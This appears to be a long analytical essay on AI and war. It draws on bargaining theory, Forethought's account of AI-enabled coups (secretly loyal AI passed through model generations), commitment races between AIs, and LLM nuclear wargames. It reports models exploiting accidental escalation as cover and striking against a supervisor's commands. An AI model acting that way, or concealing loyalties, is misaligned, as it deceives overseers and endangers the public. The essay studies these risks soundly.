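Despite the speed of the strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region almost nine months later, and few oil tankers would risk the Strait of Hormuz. Trump and Vice President Vance both acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

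In the bargaining model, a leader who underestimates the cost of war is as likely to end up in one as a leader whose cost really is that low. If A believes that war will cost it 2 when it will really cost 10, it still demands 59, and the chance of war is still 45%. A then does worse on average than if it had known the true cost and demanded 55. This case is closer to UNIDIR's worry, which was about the impression of low risk. But none of this shows that the United States would have stayed out of the war without Maven.

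People also died on the ground. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who considered the strike on a school at Minab an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare. The main lesson of The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* is that AI shortens the time between finding and hitting a target, but analysts must still know when to question its recommendations.

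AI makes war cheaper for the poorer side too. Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to Iran had used its model Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to the September 2026 CBS News article *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

Ukraine and Russia have gone further in replacing soldiers with machines. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as an important part of Ukraine's defence. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, said in 2025 that his country was striving for full autonomy. According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, the Russian military wants machines to replace soldiers and not just support them, hoping to reduce its losses and its dependence on manpower.

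### People who can say no

Dependence on manpower also limits what a leader can do. The bargaining model leaves out the people who can impose this limit. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or leak, workers can strike and taxpayers can withhold money. In October 1918 German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle against the British. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup.

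Suppose a leader needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the commanders, it rises to 64%. Real commanders' decisions would not be independent, because they watch one another. Officers who expect everyone else to obey are more likely to obey too, and those who expect a general refusal may join it. Even so, replacing commanders with machines leaves the leader fewer people to persuade.

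Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined what happens when that number falls to almost zero. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published their report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, in 2025. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. It identifies three ways such AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a country.

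The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly answers to one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order. Forethought doesn't think AI will be slavishly loyal by default, because it expects pressure to make AI follow the law. But it is hard to specify what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires.

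Secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because the AI appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The chief executive of an AI company might tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Those systems would do the same for the generation after, until the army bought robots that would obey the executive at a decisive moment. This would be very difficult now, because engineers can train only basic, easily discovered deception into AI, and doing so takes a lot of technical work by people who might talk. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink once AI does most AI research.

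The third way is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials have far better AI than everyone else. Even if the army has not adopted AI, they could use theirs to break into military systems, build weapons without human staff who might expose them, or plan a conventional seizure of power. They might also hide how capable their AI is.

In each case the AI can be perfectly intent-aligned. A secretly loyal robot betrays the army that bought it but does what its real principal wants. Forethought argues that failing at alignment would not remove the risk, because an AI with hidden aims might help with a coup and later seize power for itself. But people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI they know to be unreliable, so solving alignment removes one reason for plotters to hesitate, unless someone also builds the AI to refuse to help.

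The report is a forecast about abilities that AI systems did not have when it appeared, but its account of the human check is well grounded. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines could be just as loyal to those institutions, but only if someone designed them to be.

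### From a coup to a war

Forethought's report is about the seizure of power within a country. The further steps that would lead from there to civil or foreign war are inferences from the report and bargaining theory.

Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, often because soldiers didn't want to kill their countrymen. Machines controlled by a rival faction would fight if ordered to, so a coup that would once have ended in a day could become a civil war. This complicates the report's advice that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person can command enough of it to take over. The prospect of resistance may well deter a plotter, as intended, but if the plotter goes ahead anyway, each side would have an army to fight with.

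Loyal AI also makes it harder for factions to trust one another. A coup leader could promise generals and ministers a share of power, but Forethought notes that the leader could later replace even the closest allies with machines. The allies can foresee this, and officers who expect to be replaced may act while soldiers still take their orders. A declining state facing a rising rival has the same incentive to act early.

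Jackson and Morelli's concept of political bias helps show how loyal machines might affect the risk of foreign war. A leader's bias is their share of the gains from war divided by their share of what is at risk. In Jackson and Morelli's example, payments can keep the peace as long as this bias stays below about 2.3. Suppose a leader takes 20% of the gains and bears 10% of the losses, mostly as anger from soldiers' families and doubts in the army. The bias is 2, and a payment will prevent war. If loyal machines cut the leader's share of the losses to 5%, the bias rises to 4, and no payment the other country is willing to make will be enough.

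AI could also make a ruler less inclined to go to war. A ruler who had used AI to take over the whole economy would collect all the gains from a war and bear all the economic losses, which gives a bias of 1. Such a ruler would also have less need of a war to impress voters or keep generals busy. But wars also kill people, and a ruler who depends on nobody may care little about their lives.

Soldiers who could refuse were also a weaker check on foreign wars. The German sailors who refused in 1918 had obeyed for four years. Armies have more often refused to shoot at their own people, or to go on with a war they were losing, than to begin one abroad. Removing soldiers who can refuse should therefore do more to enable coups and repression than to start wars between states. In Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*, the political scientist Michael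 Horowitz and his co-authors made a similar distinction for drones in 2016. They expected drones to make some states, especially democracies, more willing to attack suspected militants, and thought they might help authoritarian governments control their own populations.

Secret loyalty could lead to war in another way if a foreign adversary inserted it, a possibility Forethought mentions. Suppose B has secretly corrupted A's robots. B knows that A would lose a war, but telling A would prompt it to repair them. A keeps making demands as if it were strong, and B has no reason to accept them. Japan had the same difficulty with Russia in 1904.

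Foreign threats may in turn weaken domestic checks on leaders. Forethought expects governments to deploy military AI most hastily, and with the fewest safeguards, during war or the threat of it. A leader who wanted an army that could not refuse orders would find it easiest to get one during a crisis with a foreign rival.

### Rules about who decides to kill

One way to keep people able to refuse is to require a human decision before a weapon kills. The public seems to want that requirement. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026, just before the war with Iran. They asked about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether the AI helped to kill and how much it decided on its own. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

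But people did not oppose military AI as such. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it.

Governments have not agreed on binding rules for machines that kill without human control. Decisions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons need consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block them. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries including Brazil, Austria and Mexico proposed negotiating limits on such machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord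 by 2028, with no commitment that it will be binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Activists said that armed drones had already chosen and struck targets by themselves in a few instances, but that no military had yet widely deployed drones that do this.

A rule of this kind would preserve less of the old check than it might seem to. At the pace of the first day in Iran, one officer reviewing every target without sleep would have had 86 seconds for each. Jungherr and colleagues stress that a person who formally approves a strike has meaningful control only if they understand what the system is doing and can step in. The rule would also not set a minimum number of people a leader needs. If one operator could properly supervise 100 drones, a leader with 10,000 drones would need only 100 operators, and 100 people who will never refuse are much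 easier to find than 10,000.

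## Escalation that no principal ordered

People in a chain of command can notice mistakes as well as refuse orders. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. An AI in his place could have served the Soviet government faithfully and still passed the warning on as real. Any resulting war would have been what Clifton and colleagues call unendorsed, since the government would not have approved of it.

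### Two failures at once

*When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Clifton et al., 2022) comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that combined to cause it, to explain how two intent-aligned AIs could fight a war that their principals would have rejected. According to the tree, this happens only if an AI lacks a skill that cooperation requires or misreads its principal's wishes, and if consulting the principal also fails to stop the war.

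The AI might lack the skill to tell a bluff from a real threat, or to design a promise that the other side can check. It could also misjudge how bad the principal thinks a particular war would be, or how the principal would want it to bargain, for instance whether to risk a breakdown in talks to get better terms.

Consultation should catch many of these mistakes, especially if the AI asks before it does anything irreversible. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 5% of crises that would lead to war unless caught, and asking catches 80% of these mistakes. War then follows in 1% of crises. But making a mistake and failing to ask tend to occur together, because an AI that is confident in its mistake sees no need to ask.

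An AI may have no time to ask its principal what to do, as when an air-defence system has less than a minute to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. It may also be unable to reach its principal, because the enemy has jammed the link to an underwater drone or killed the leader whose wishes the AI was following. If the leader has been killed, as Iran's supreme leader was on the first day of the 2026 war, the AI may have to guess which of several successors it serves. Even a reply may not help, because a minister who knows about the crisis only from the AI's summaries will probably approve a plan that rests on an error in them.

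Better intent alignment would make an AI less likely to misread its principal's wishes and more willing to ask about them. It would do little to fix gaps in the AI's skills, and it would not lengthen the warning time or restore a broken communications link.

Clifton and colleagues accept that loyal AIs could eventually do much of the research on avoiding conflict, far faster than people can. They advise leaving any research that can wait to those AIs. Their priority is to keep loyal AIs from making bad commitments early on, and they would like overseers to have a manual for this.

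Alignment should help most with AIs that want conflict. Developers might train two AIs side by side and keep whichever scores higher. An AI can win by raising its own score or by lowering its rival's, so the training may produce an AI that wants to harm its rivals. Clifton and colleagues argue that developers could remove this pressure by not rewarding AIs for beating each other, even if they had little other control over what the AIs came to want.

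### Binding oneself before the other side does

The game of chicken shows how two loyal negotiators can cause a war that neither side wants. Two drivers race towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

In the earlier example of the province worth 100, war costs governments A and B 10 each and is worth 40 to either. Suppose each government's AI can bind itself to fight unless it gets 55. It might do this by handing the talks to a subordinate system with fixed instructions that the other side can inspect, the kind of commitment the Center on Long-Term Risk has in mind. An AI that stays flexible will accept 45 if the other side has bound itself, because 45 is better than war.

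| | B's AI stays flexible | B's AI binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A's AI stays flexible | 50 each | 45 for A, 55 for B |
| A's AI binds itself | 55 for A, 45 for B | War, worth 40 to each |

Each AI has to choose before it learns what the other has done. If A's AI thinks there is a probability q that B's AI has bound itself, binding itself is worth 55 − 15q to A on average and staying flexible is worth 50 − 5q, so binding is better for A when q is less than a half. If both AIs estimate each other correctly and each binds itself half the time, a quarter of such disputes end in war. Each side then gets 47.5 on average, less than it would get from an even split.

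Now suppose a war would actually cost A 30, because its government cares more about casualties than the AI realises. War is then worth only 20 to A, and binding itself makes sense only if q is less than one in six. An AI that puts q at 30% and the cost of war at 10 will bind itself, because it expects 50.5 from binding and 48.5 from staying flexible. Given the true cost of war, its government can expect only 44.5 from binding, so it would have told the AI to stay flexible. Asking the government would have prevented the mistake, but the AI may not ask if it fears B will bind itself in the meantime.

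DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes more generally how such commitments clash. Each AI chooses a program, which is a bargaining procedure that can depend on the other AI's program. A program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. Bargaining starts once each AI knows which program the other has committed to. The AIs divide the prize if their demands are compatible, but if their programs lock in incompatible demands, each AI carries out its fallback, which may be war.

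Before bargaining starts, an AI can fully or partly commit itself. It can also open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other side's commitments, or spend the time thinking and developing better ways to commit. The danger is that each AI locks in a high demand without knowing what the other has done. This can happen by accident, since news of a commitment may take time to arrive.

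It can also happen because an AI chooses not to learn what the other AI has committed to. B's AI has an incentive to make an aggressive commitment only if it expects A's AI to find out and give way. A's AI can remove that incentive by closing its channels until it has made its own commitment. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky because B's AI might do the same.

A program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash would have prevented war in the table. But B's AI has a reason to demand more if it expects to meet such a program, so A's AI may do better with a program that never lowers its demand. An AI that waits to see the other side's commitment before making its own also gives the other side a reason to demand more, if the other side expects it to wait.

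War is possible even under DiGiovanni's assumptions that neither side has secrets and that each believes the other's commitments. The two sides fight because they can bind themselves to carry out a threat, unlike in Fearon's commitment problem, where war results from their inability to commit to a peaceful promise.

The model leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers, but it doesn't assume that the AIs predict each other correctly. In the game of chicken, if each AI puts the chance that the other has bound itself at only 20%, both will bind themselves and war is certain. Greater intelligence might not help, because even extremely capable AIs could start from different assumptions and so make incompatible demands, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

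Better intent alignment would therefore leave most of this problem unsolved and could make it worse, because a threat is more believable if the other side knows that the AI will carry it out as instructed. The same reliability could help rivals keep an agreement, and a loyal AI would also obey a rule against binding itself without its principal's approval. In the example, that rule would leave a government 5 worse off if the other side stayed flexible. If the other side had already bound itself, the rule would leave the government 5 better off, or 25 better off if its actual loss from war were 30.

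### Faster than people can follow

Human negotiations can last for months, but fighting between machines may be over before a government minister hears of it. Nay argues in *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* that intent-aligned AIs would act on their principals' wishes too quickly for any existing human process to resolve the resulting conflicts, which would then probably escalate out of control. But speed alone doesn't determine whether a conflict escalates or subsides.

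Suppose each side's AI answers every hostile act with one 10% stronger. After 50 replies, the latest act is about 117 times as strong as the first. If each reply is 10% weaker instead, the acts soon become negligible. Officers who took an hour over each reply would need about two days to reach the fiftieth and might well notice the trend, whereas machines that took a second over each would reach it in under a minute.

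Whether the exchange grows depends on both systems. If A's AI replies with 25% more force than it received and B's with 25% less, the exchange dies out, but it grows if B buys a copy of A's system. A government that tests only its own AI can't tell which will happen. It might reasonably approve of its AI's rule for replying and still oppose the war that the two rules produce together.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on each other. A milder case of this kind occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. An exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Nobody can impose such a pause on two armies,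 as an exchange can on its traders, unless their governments agree to it beforehand.

Clarke and Whittlestone also worry that an AI used for strategic planning might wrongly warn of an imminent attack. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm goes off, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1%.

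With a few more minutes, officers could check a separate sensor that also detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm one time in 100. The chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000 if this sensor shows nothing, and rises to about half if it also gives an alarm. Without those minutes, a commander has to decide based on the first alarm alone.

The two sides' warnings can also reinforce each other. If A puts its forces on alert after a false alarm, B's sensors will correctly detect that A is preparing for war. B then goes on alert too, which seems to confirm A's original alarm.

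An AI that calculates the odds correctly would hold back after a single alarm. But alignment doesn't give an AI better sensors or more time to use them. Alignment would help with a different fault, where an AI opens fire when its orders don't allow it.

Governments may still hand over such decisions, because a state whose officers take ten minutes to approve each reply is at a disadvantage against one whose AI replies in a second. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that competitive pressure could lead states to automate too early. They add that a faster and more complicated conflict could produce more mistakes even if people still make the decisions.

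Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). These promises still allow states to use AI to shape the analysis that leaders rely on and to direct conventional fighting that might precede nuclear use.

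Better alignment could tempt governments to delegate more. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error in 1% of crises, and officers who review its decisions catch nine errors out of ten. One crisis in 1,000 then goes wrong. If engineers halve the AI's error rate and the government responds by removing the officers to save time, one crisis in 200 goes wrong, five times as many as before. If the officers had stayed, the same improvement would have halved the danger.

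### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Researchers have tried to observe escalation by having language models play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) used five models, now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to run eight invented countries through 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each simulation began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and that each country could choose from 27 actions. All the models escalated at first, none had de-escalated by the end, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that nuclear attacks were rare.

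Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached three levels of escalation.

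| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Nuclear threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the first of these levels in 95% of the games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher actions on the scale are only threats, so the figure may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

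Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents, after choosing several limited strikes in one game and a final warning in the other. Under this rule, every nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme, and only the side that took the action would know that the escalation was accidental.

These accidents are the closest the experiment came to escalation that nobody ordered, and the models did not always try to repair the damage. In several games Claude reasoned that its own accident might give it cover for a deliberate escalation, since the opponent couldn't tell the difference. A human government might also be tempted to do this, but one that wanted to avoid war would want its adviser to suggest telling the other side about the accident.

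GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike 17% of the time and never won. With one, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

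The rules of the game also rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side had taken the more extreme action, and a big enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. These incentives make it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, a result Payne calls "somewhat alarming". Even under these rules, when GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

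A much simpler experiment also found that models respond to the end of a game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games with four models, in which each player could attack or do nothing. The instructions ranked attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, followed by peace, mutual attack and being attacked. When two players didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. Adding a third player raised this to 81%. When two players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

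When the players could send each other messages, the rate fell to 42.5%. Almost all the wars in both the original version and the version with messages began in the first round, before anyone could read a message. The prospect of talking therefore seems to have caused most of the drop.

Models look far more restrained when they answer a single question. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 expert-written crisis scenarios, with a real nuclear-armed state in each leading role. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They made nuclear threats much more often, in up to 22% of a model's answers.

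Payne's results differ partly because they count games instead of individual answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include one. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the choice of models or the way one side's escalation provokes the other.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something milder on others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That gap may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. A difference that depends on language is harder to defend. Touchent,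 in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

None of these figures shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared human experts with teams of experts simulated by models, in separate games about a US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The models could be more aggressive than the people, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably. The game had no nuclear options.

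*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with teams of students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about as often.

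The students also chose harsher actions in the second round, so the models were not alone in escalating, though Claude and Gemini escalated the most. There was only about one student decision to compare with each model's choice, and it isn't clear how often two student teams would have agreed.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players and argued that nobody yet knows whether AI escalation comes from the model, the role it has to play or the rules. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, notes a further problem with open-ended games in which a model also acts as referee, because its output then determines both what a country attempts and what results. Matlin thinks such games are useful for exposing failures in AI advisers but can't show that an adviser is safe. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your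 Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that could imitate human decisions would capture how strange people are.

In most of the experiments, the models played leaders rather than advising them, so they had no separate principal whose wishes they could misread. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take great risks, so a model that played the part recklessly was arguably doing what the researcher wanted. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better intent alignment should make that rarer. It should also make answers vary less from one run to the next, since the principal's wishes are the same each time.

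It is less clear that alignment would prevent what GPT-5.2 did under a deadline, because some principals would rather risk nuclear war than accept defeat. In a more informative experiment, researchers would tell a model how much its government was willing to give up to avoid war, and let it ask questions, though asking would use up time. They could then count how often the model started a war that its government would have refused.

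## Whether AI can help rivals reach and keep agreements

An AI that knows how much its government would concede to avoid a war can look for a deal within that limit. Fearon argues that when rivals would both prefer a deal to war, they fight mainly because they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other's promises. If intent-aligned AI eased either problem, it could make war less likely.

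### Finding out who would win

In the earlier example, governments A and B could not agree on how to divide a province worth 100, because each put its own chance of winning at 0.65. Part of the disagreement may be honest error, since wars are very hard to predict. If each government had a capable AI work through the same public facts, they might disagree less. A bargaining range would exist once their estimates summed to less than 1.2, for example at 0.59 each, even though both governments would still be too optimistic. Alignment helps here, because a minister has little reason to accept an unwelcome forecast from an AI that may have aims of its own.

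Public facts leave out whatever each side is hiding. In 1904, for example, Japan had to hide its war plan from Russia. An AI mediator might solve this problem if both governments let it read their secret war plans, propose how to divide what they were disputing, and then erase what it had read. Russia could then have learned that Japan was strong without learning why.

The mediator would need to check what the governments told it. In Jackson and Morelli's example, B can't tell whether it faces a strong A, for which war is worth 65, or an equally likely weak one, for which it is worth 15. A mediator that can only listen can't tell either, so it has to offer at least 65 to any A that claims to be strong. That leaves B with at most 35, less than the 40 it can expect from war, so B refuses. A mediator that can inspect A's forces can propose 75 for a strong A and 25 for a weak one, which gives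 each side 10 more than war would.

If A is weak, it would rather keep the inspectors out, but B can treat a refusal as a sign of weakness. A mediator that both sides trust is harder to find. An AI that does what A wants is no use to B as a judge, so the two governments would have to build the mediator together, and each would search it for a secret loyalty to the other. B could also infer from a proposal of 75 that A is strong, and use that in its planning if the talks then collapsed.

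After rivals reach a deal, AI could check far more satellite images, shipping records and electricity data for cheating than human inspectors can. Suppose a government would gain 20 by breaking a treaty undetected and lose 30 if caught. It will cheat if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 40%, so monitoring that raises its estimate from 20% to 60% will deter it. This works only if the other side can still punish the cheating after discovering it, and a sudden breakthrough in AI might make that impossible.

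The same technology can help governments to lie. Suppose B has no mediator, but its intelligence service judges A's strength correctly 80% of the time. B does best to concede 65 if it thinks A is more than about 71% likely to be strong, and otherwise to offer only 15. It therefore concedes when its service reports that A is strong. War then happens only when a strong A looks weak, which lowers the chance of war from 50% to 10%. Now suppose A uses AI to forge radio traffic and design dummy weapons, so that a weak A passes for strong 40% of the time instead of 20%. A report of strength is now right only about 67% of the time, which is below the 71% threshold, so B stops conceding and the chance of war returns to 50%. AI may eventually expose such forgeries, but there is no strong reason to expect detection to improve faster than deception.

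### Merging instead of promising

Even with full information, rivals would still have to trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose both sides know that A would have a 90% chance of conquering B in a war, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A winning on nine of the ten faces. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%.

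This example comes from an online discussion of whether AIs could enforce deals more easily than people can. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger firm working for its owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs could merge by combining their goals.

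Two AIs could do this by building a successor together, checking its design, and handing over everything they control. To prevent cheating, they could design the successor to act for A's AI alone if B's AI withheld its resources, and vice versa. It would carry out the compromise only after both had handed over their resources, so neither would lose by going first. If such a successor controlled both armies and divided the province evenly every year, a declining side would no longer have to fear what its rival might demand later.

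Commenters doubted several parts of this. An AI's goals may be spread across a neural network rather than stored as a list that another AI could read and combine with its own. Dai replied that AIs might isolate the relevant parts of the network, and that AIs built to make this easy would outcompete the rest. Another post, *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, compares reading another AI's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Researchers would need much better tools for interpreting AI before AIs could coordinate this way. AIs may also be harder to punish than people, since a program that breaks a deal can copy itself elsewhere, while a person would have to physically hide.

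Another commenter thought the main obstacle to cooperation is deciding how to divide the gains. Dai thought enforcement was the bigger problem and gave the example of large companies, where people can't end shirking and infighting just by agreeing to stop.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to settle the Cuban missile crisis, because skill at bargaining doesn't determine which of several acceptable deals to choose. Suppose A and B both know that A has a 0.7 chance of winning, and that any share for A between 60 and 80 is better for both than war. A's AI considers 70 fair, because it gives each side the same gain over fighting. B's AI considers 60 fair, because it is the closest to an even split that A could accept. If each AI would rather fight than accept less than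 it considers fair, in order to avoid being exploited, the result is war. The AIs could negotiate over which standard of fairness to use, but each standard favours one side, so they would face the same problem again.

Separate training could produce such differences by accident. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48%, but across 15 small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. AIs from two rival laboratories might likewise learn different ideas of an acceptable offer.

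The Center on Long-Term Risk would like developers to agree on compatible training methods, or to build one joint system, while they still can't tell which of them a given rule would favour. That uncertainty is a good reason to act early, but in a close race each developer may settle on its design before it sees the other's.

### Why obedience reassures nobody else

Dai also noticed that if people can shut an AI down or change how it works, it seemingly can't merge with an AI that nobody controls or that other people control differently. Most designs for loyal AI would keep such controls. If A's government can recall its half of the joint successor, B gains very little from the merger.

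Agreements other than mergers have the same problem. Suppose a government that is growing stronger puts its AI in charge of keeping a promise to split the province evenly for ten years. If the government orders the AI to take more next year, an AI that obeys any order will do so. Putting the AI in charge therefore makes the promise no more believable than the government's own word.

For the AI to help, it would have to uphold the government's earlier order against its later one. In the example based on Powell's model, attacking at once was worth 4.5 to the declining side, and waiting was worth at most 1.4. Suppose the rising side gives up the whole of the first year's yield and promises an even split for the other nine, and that its AI will hold it to the promise with probability h. Waiting is then worth

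1 + 4.5h + 0.4(1 − h).

This exceeds 4.5 when h is above about 76%, so a promise has to be quite reliable to keep the peace, but not perfectly reliable.

A government that can retrain or replace its AI can still get out of a deal, even if it sincerely wanted to bind itself and told the AI to ignore any later change of mind. An intent-aligned AI might follow that instruction, but it would then be serving the government's past wishes against its present ones.

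### Proving restraint in advance

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They imagine that it acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival, which they call "trampling", and that its rivals might start a preventive war to prevent this. The United States would have to convince them beforehand that it would leave them alone. Since it could say so without meaning it, Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek.

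| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that it could break only by damaging its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The immediate expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party |

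Sunk costs work badly as signals here because an aggressive government gains more from appearing restrained than a restrained one does. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war. An aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating its rival later, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If the rival will attack unless it sees a costly signal, a restrained government will sacrifice up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one will sacrifice up to 60, because the signal both prevents the war and preserves the later gain of 50. Any signal costly enough to deter the aggressive government would deter the restrained one too, so sending it doesn't show that a government is restrained. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

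Tying hands is more promising because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word. A penalty of 50 or more would stop even an aggressive government from doing so, so the rival would no longer need to know which kind of government it faced.

Finding a large enough penalty is difficult. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gains from it. Other states usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs their cooperation. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A government's behavior under today's constraints may be a poor guide to how it would act with far more power, and a penalty that looks enormous now may be trivial after AI has transformed its economy.

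A deposit that a state loses if it breaks an agreement doesn't rely on angry voters or allies to punish the breach. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But the deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from conquest. A state that could easily defeat its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack the host country and its rivals at the same time.

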